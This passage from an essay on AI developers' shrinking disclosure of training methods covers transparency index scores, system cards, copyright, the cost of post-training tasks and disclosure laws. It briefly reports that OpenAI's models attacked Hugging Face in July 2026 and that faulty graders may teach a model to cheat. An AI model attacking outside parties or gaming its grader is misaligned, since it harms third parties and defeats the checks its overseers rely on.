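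Still, there are signs that companies are disclosing less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only about half the companies disclosed all their training stages and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

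The total score does not reliably show how much of a recipe is public, because most of the indicators cover other things, such as usage policies and incident reporting. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it had described R1's training in great detail. R1 averaged 33% across the index's 15 main topics, below o3's 38%, because DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about how people use its models or how it monitors them.

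The 34 indicators on how companies build their models are more relevant here. They cover data, computation, training stages and cost. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about computation for the models that probably used the most of it.

### Training in current system cards

Companies now usually publish a system card with each major model, mainly to describe its risks and safety tests. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in two short paragraphs. The first mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter that removes some personal information. The second explains that all of OpenAI's reasoning models, including Astra, learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

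Lambert lists the latest GPT models as examples of merged specialists, but that section of the card does not mention merging. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* does report one hardware figure from OpenAI, more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. Calculating the amount of computation would also require knowing the type of chip, how long the chips ran and how efficiently.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the November model's card and earlier summaries.

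### Rivals, misuse and lawsuits

There is good evidence that competition, the first reason OpenAI gave, helps explain the secrecy. Rivals adopt published methods quickly. In 2026, for example, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA were all merging specialist models. The timing also fits, because OpenAI described InstructGPT's training eight months before ChatGPT showed how valuable such training could be, and became secretive four months after ChatGPT came out.

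Competition and safety can be hard to separate, however, because keeping a method from competitors also keeps it from developers who might use it carelessly. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the Fable 5 card that it had limited Claude's help with building frontier language models, including pre-training pipelines. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company justified the new limits by citing how quickly AI can now advance its own development, and later revised them.

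Concern about misuse is older than GPT-4. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared abuse, then published the full model nine months later. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a dangerous model's weights, and perhaps the details of its safety training, since these could help people get around that training. But it is a weaker reason to withhold the number of preference comparisons. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they leave out other information, yet both describe how they protect their weights from theft.

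Copyright better explains why companies withhold their data sources. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, and a list of sources could help the next plaintiff. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models listed the sources of their training text and the share of each. In July, when authors sued Meta over their books, the Llama 2 paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change. The Llama 2 paper still described post-training at length, so lawsuits over books do not explain why other companies stopped disclosing their training stages or the size of a KL penalty.

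Contracts with data suppliers may also forbid disclosure. The index generally still gives a company the point if it states clearly that a contract prevents it from answering. Only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, so contracts cannot account for most of the missing points unless they also forbid companies from mentioning the restriction.

Fear of distillation explains less of the secrecy about training recipes. A rival can distil a model by training on its answers, which it can get as an ordinary customer, without knowing how the developer trained it. The fear does give companies a reason to withhold demonstrations and a model's full reasoning, because rivals could train on both, much as DeepSeek trained smaller models on demonstrations generated by R1.

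IBM earned all 34 points for how it built its model, which shows that full disclosure is possible for a company. It also published how it spent roughly $10 million on an 8-billion-parameter model. Data processing cost $4 million, and the search for good settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments cost $2 million each. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies are largely free to choose how open they are. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask what went into a model. It also gave up less by publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because a small model's recipe contains little for the leading companies to copy.

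### Why outsiders cannot easily rebuild the recipes

Secrecy would matter less if universities and non-profits could work out comparable recipes themselves. Lambert, who now runs a non-profit for post-training research, argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for most groups, as pre-training had by early 2023. Companies now pay for supervision during training, as well as for long attempts and grading models. After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. Lambert thinks enough money and commitment could solve the problem.

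High costs leave fewer outsiders able to test a published recipe or develop an alternative to a secret one, though they do not stop a company from describing what it did. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert lists several subjects that public research has barely explored, including how developers shape a model's character, how the results of reinforcement learning grow with its scale, and how to build open tasks for it.

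The shortage of open tasks would remain even with more money for computing. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that pre-training uses documents, which people had been writing and archiving for decades for other reasons. The non-profit Common Crawl alone holds about 10 petabytes of web data that anyone can use. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Each requires four things:

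- a "world", such as a copy of a software project with everything it needs to run
- an intent, or what somebody wants done
- tools for acting in that world
- a grader that judges the result

Most human work leaves no record of all four. Software comes closest, because programmers save every version of their code, write down what they want changed and test the results automatically. Hall uses the benchmark SWE-bench to show how much is lost even there. Its creators collected just over 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 Python projects:

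| Step | Remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests collected | just over 90,000 |
| Accepted, linked to a described problem and with a changed test | 11,407 |
| Could be rebuilt and run | 2,294 |

OpenAI later hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for removal because of problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were also faulty. If the same rates applied to all 2,294 tasks, about 6 in every 1,000 of the original pull requests would have become sound tasks. Training can tolerate more flawed tasks than a benchmark can, although a task with a faulty grader may teach a model to cheat.

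Filtering web text selects from material that already exists, but part of what a task needs may never have been written down, so Hall compares building tasks to manufacturing. This also means that companies lose more by publishing. Releasing a method for filtering web pages helps rivals make better use of text they can already get, while releasing tasks gives away something the company paid people to make.

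### What companies still publish

Many developers of open-weight models still write detailed reports. DeepSeek's paper on R1 and Xiaomi's on MiMo-V2-Flash describe the training stages, the algorithms and the effect of each step. These companies may gain more from outside developers adopting their models than they lose by helping rivals. But they usually don't release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with the data and training code.

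OpenAI and Anthropic have become more open about the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both much longer than the instructions that InstructGPT's labellers received. These documents let users compare a model's conduct with its maker's stated intentions, but they explain little about how training produced that conduct. For example, OpenAI reports that it built new protections for under-18s into GPT-6 Astra's post-training and that the model did better than its predecessor in all six test categories, but it does not describe the demonstrations or rewards it used.

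Both companies also published pre-training losses in late 2026, the first figures in years that let outsiders compare base models from the same company. Anthropic describes some of its alignment experiments in detail, down to the number of training tokens, but these mostly used older models.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for the amount of text, the highest of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so even a correct answer can be uninformative. OpenAI named one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the space for the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of website, such as patent repositories and legal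 resources.

The form's questions about synthetic and other data come closest to covering post-training. OpenAI said that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated some of the training data. It also uses specialised models, some from other companies, which may write examples of instruction following, reasoning and safe behaviour. Experienced professionals created data based on real office work. OpenAI also said that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which matters when comparing it with GPT-5.6. But the form has no questions about training stages or the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, and OpenAI did not provide this information. The Act also requires companies to keep a description of their training process for the EU's AI Office, but they do not have to publish it.

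California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a company to publish its training methods or data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires only a high-level summary of training datasets.

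SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Outsiders often cannot tell which models meet this threshold, because companies seldom publish the total. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish it almost immediately, since they already know it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the public deserves to know what is going on. The total would combine pre-training and post-training, so researchers studying what each stage contributes would need separate figures.

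### What outsiders cannot check

Without the base models, researchers cannot compare GPT-6 Astra with its base over many attempts. They also cannot rule out that a model did well on a benchmark because its training data included the same or similar questions. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

A good score on a safety test also means little to readers who do not know what the model trained on, as Anthropic's experiments with near-copies of a test showed. OpenAI revised Astra's card six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests it had built after training. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for this because they cannot search the training data for similar cases.

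Outsiders also know less about whose judgement shaped the model. The InstructGPT paper described the labellers and their instructions. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI mentions vendors and "experienced professionals", but not how many people took part, where they live or what instructions they received.
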